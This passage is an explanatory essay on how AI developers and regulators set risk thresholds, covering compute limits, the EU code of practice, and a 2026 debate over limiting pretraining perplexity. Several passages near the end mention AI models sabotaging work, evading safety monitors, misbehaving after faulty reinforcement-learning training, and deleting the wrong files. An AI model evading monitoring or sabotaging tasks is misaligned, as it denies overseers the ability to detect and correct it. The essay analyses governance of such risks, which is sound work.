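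Even so, this approach has an advantage over choosing an ability directly, because anyone who wants to move the threshold has to say which estimate has changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers' frameworks name in advance abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. But if a framework doesn't state the level of risk behind an ability threshold, the company can change the threshold while claiming that its standards are the same.

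Computing power is much easier to measure, and developers can predict it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Koessler and her colleagues thought computing power a very imperfect guide to risk and recommended it only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look.

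The capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to rises as training methods improve, because developers can get a more capable model from the same number of calculations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Outsiders had estimated far more. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶, which would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models unless officials lowered it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can change it or designate a model that falls below it.

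The EU supplements the compute threshold with a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to define levels of systemic risk in measurable terms, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and leave a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, improvements in a model after testing, and safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take measures such as holding back or withdrawing the model.

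The code therefore calls for both a buffer and a response, but it does not set the size of the buffer, and each company proposes its own acceptance criteria. In the buffer example, one company could choose to act at 81.4 and another at 92, and each could give reasons. Unlike with a purely private policy, the EU's AI Office can question those reasons, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether companies keep their buffers under competitive pressure will depend on how often the office uses those powers.

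### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

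Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the first of two main training stages, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the second stage, mostly reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing well.

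Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

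In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal for evolving limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if the milestones are definite. A rule that lets a developer go further only once its monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts is a real constraint, even though it is temporary. But if the rule only requires "sufficient" safeguards, a developer can argue each time that safeguards sufficient for the last model are sufficient for a slightly more capable one. The tolerance premise would then apply to the safeguards instead of the models.

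Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses what models learn after pretraining. Three of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of a general index of ability, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

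OpenAI's record suggests how long progress could go undetected under such a limit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But it has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz thinks the industry needs better ways to track progress and wants every leading developer to publish its figures.

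Kaplan's second objection is that companies could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by the AI forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains it, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into pieces, or trained its models to predict several pieces at once, because the company might have good technical reasons.

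His third objection is that a limit on ability would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models misbehave. According to ifeng's *OpenAI Proposes a "Speed Limit" for AI* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could increase misbehaviour.

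Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would achieve, based on models whose files anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as among the best of these models overall. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a limit would at best make a year's progress take about two years. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly if companies had no other way to improve their models.

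Larsen and his colleagues still support the proposal. They think a measurable limit is harder to evade than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and that companies could amend the limit as its faults appeared. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that broke the limit, or waited for others to relax it, could then use all those methods at once, taking one very large step instead of the series of small ones the limit was meant to control.

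Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could check models the public never sees. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks progress in monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

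Several measures are harder to game than one, as long as a developer has to stop when any of them reaches its limit. A developer that may weigh them against each other can excuse a slightly worse result on one with a slightly better result on another, and do so again at the next release. Kaplan's index of finished ability would also need its own buffer, because it has the same margin of error as Anthropic's recent scores, where the last two steps were far too small to distinguish.

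Neither company's proposal limits misbehaviour directly. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring comes closest, but a model that cannot evade its monitors could still openly delete the wrong files.
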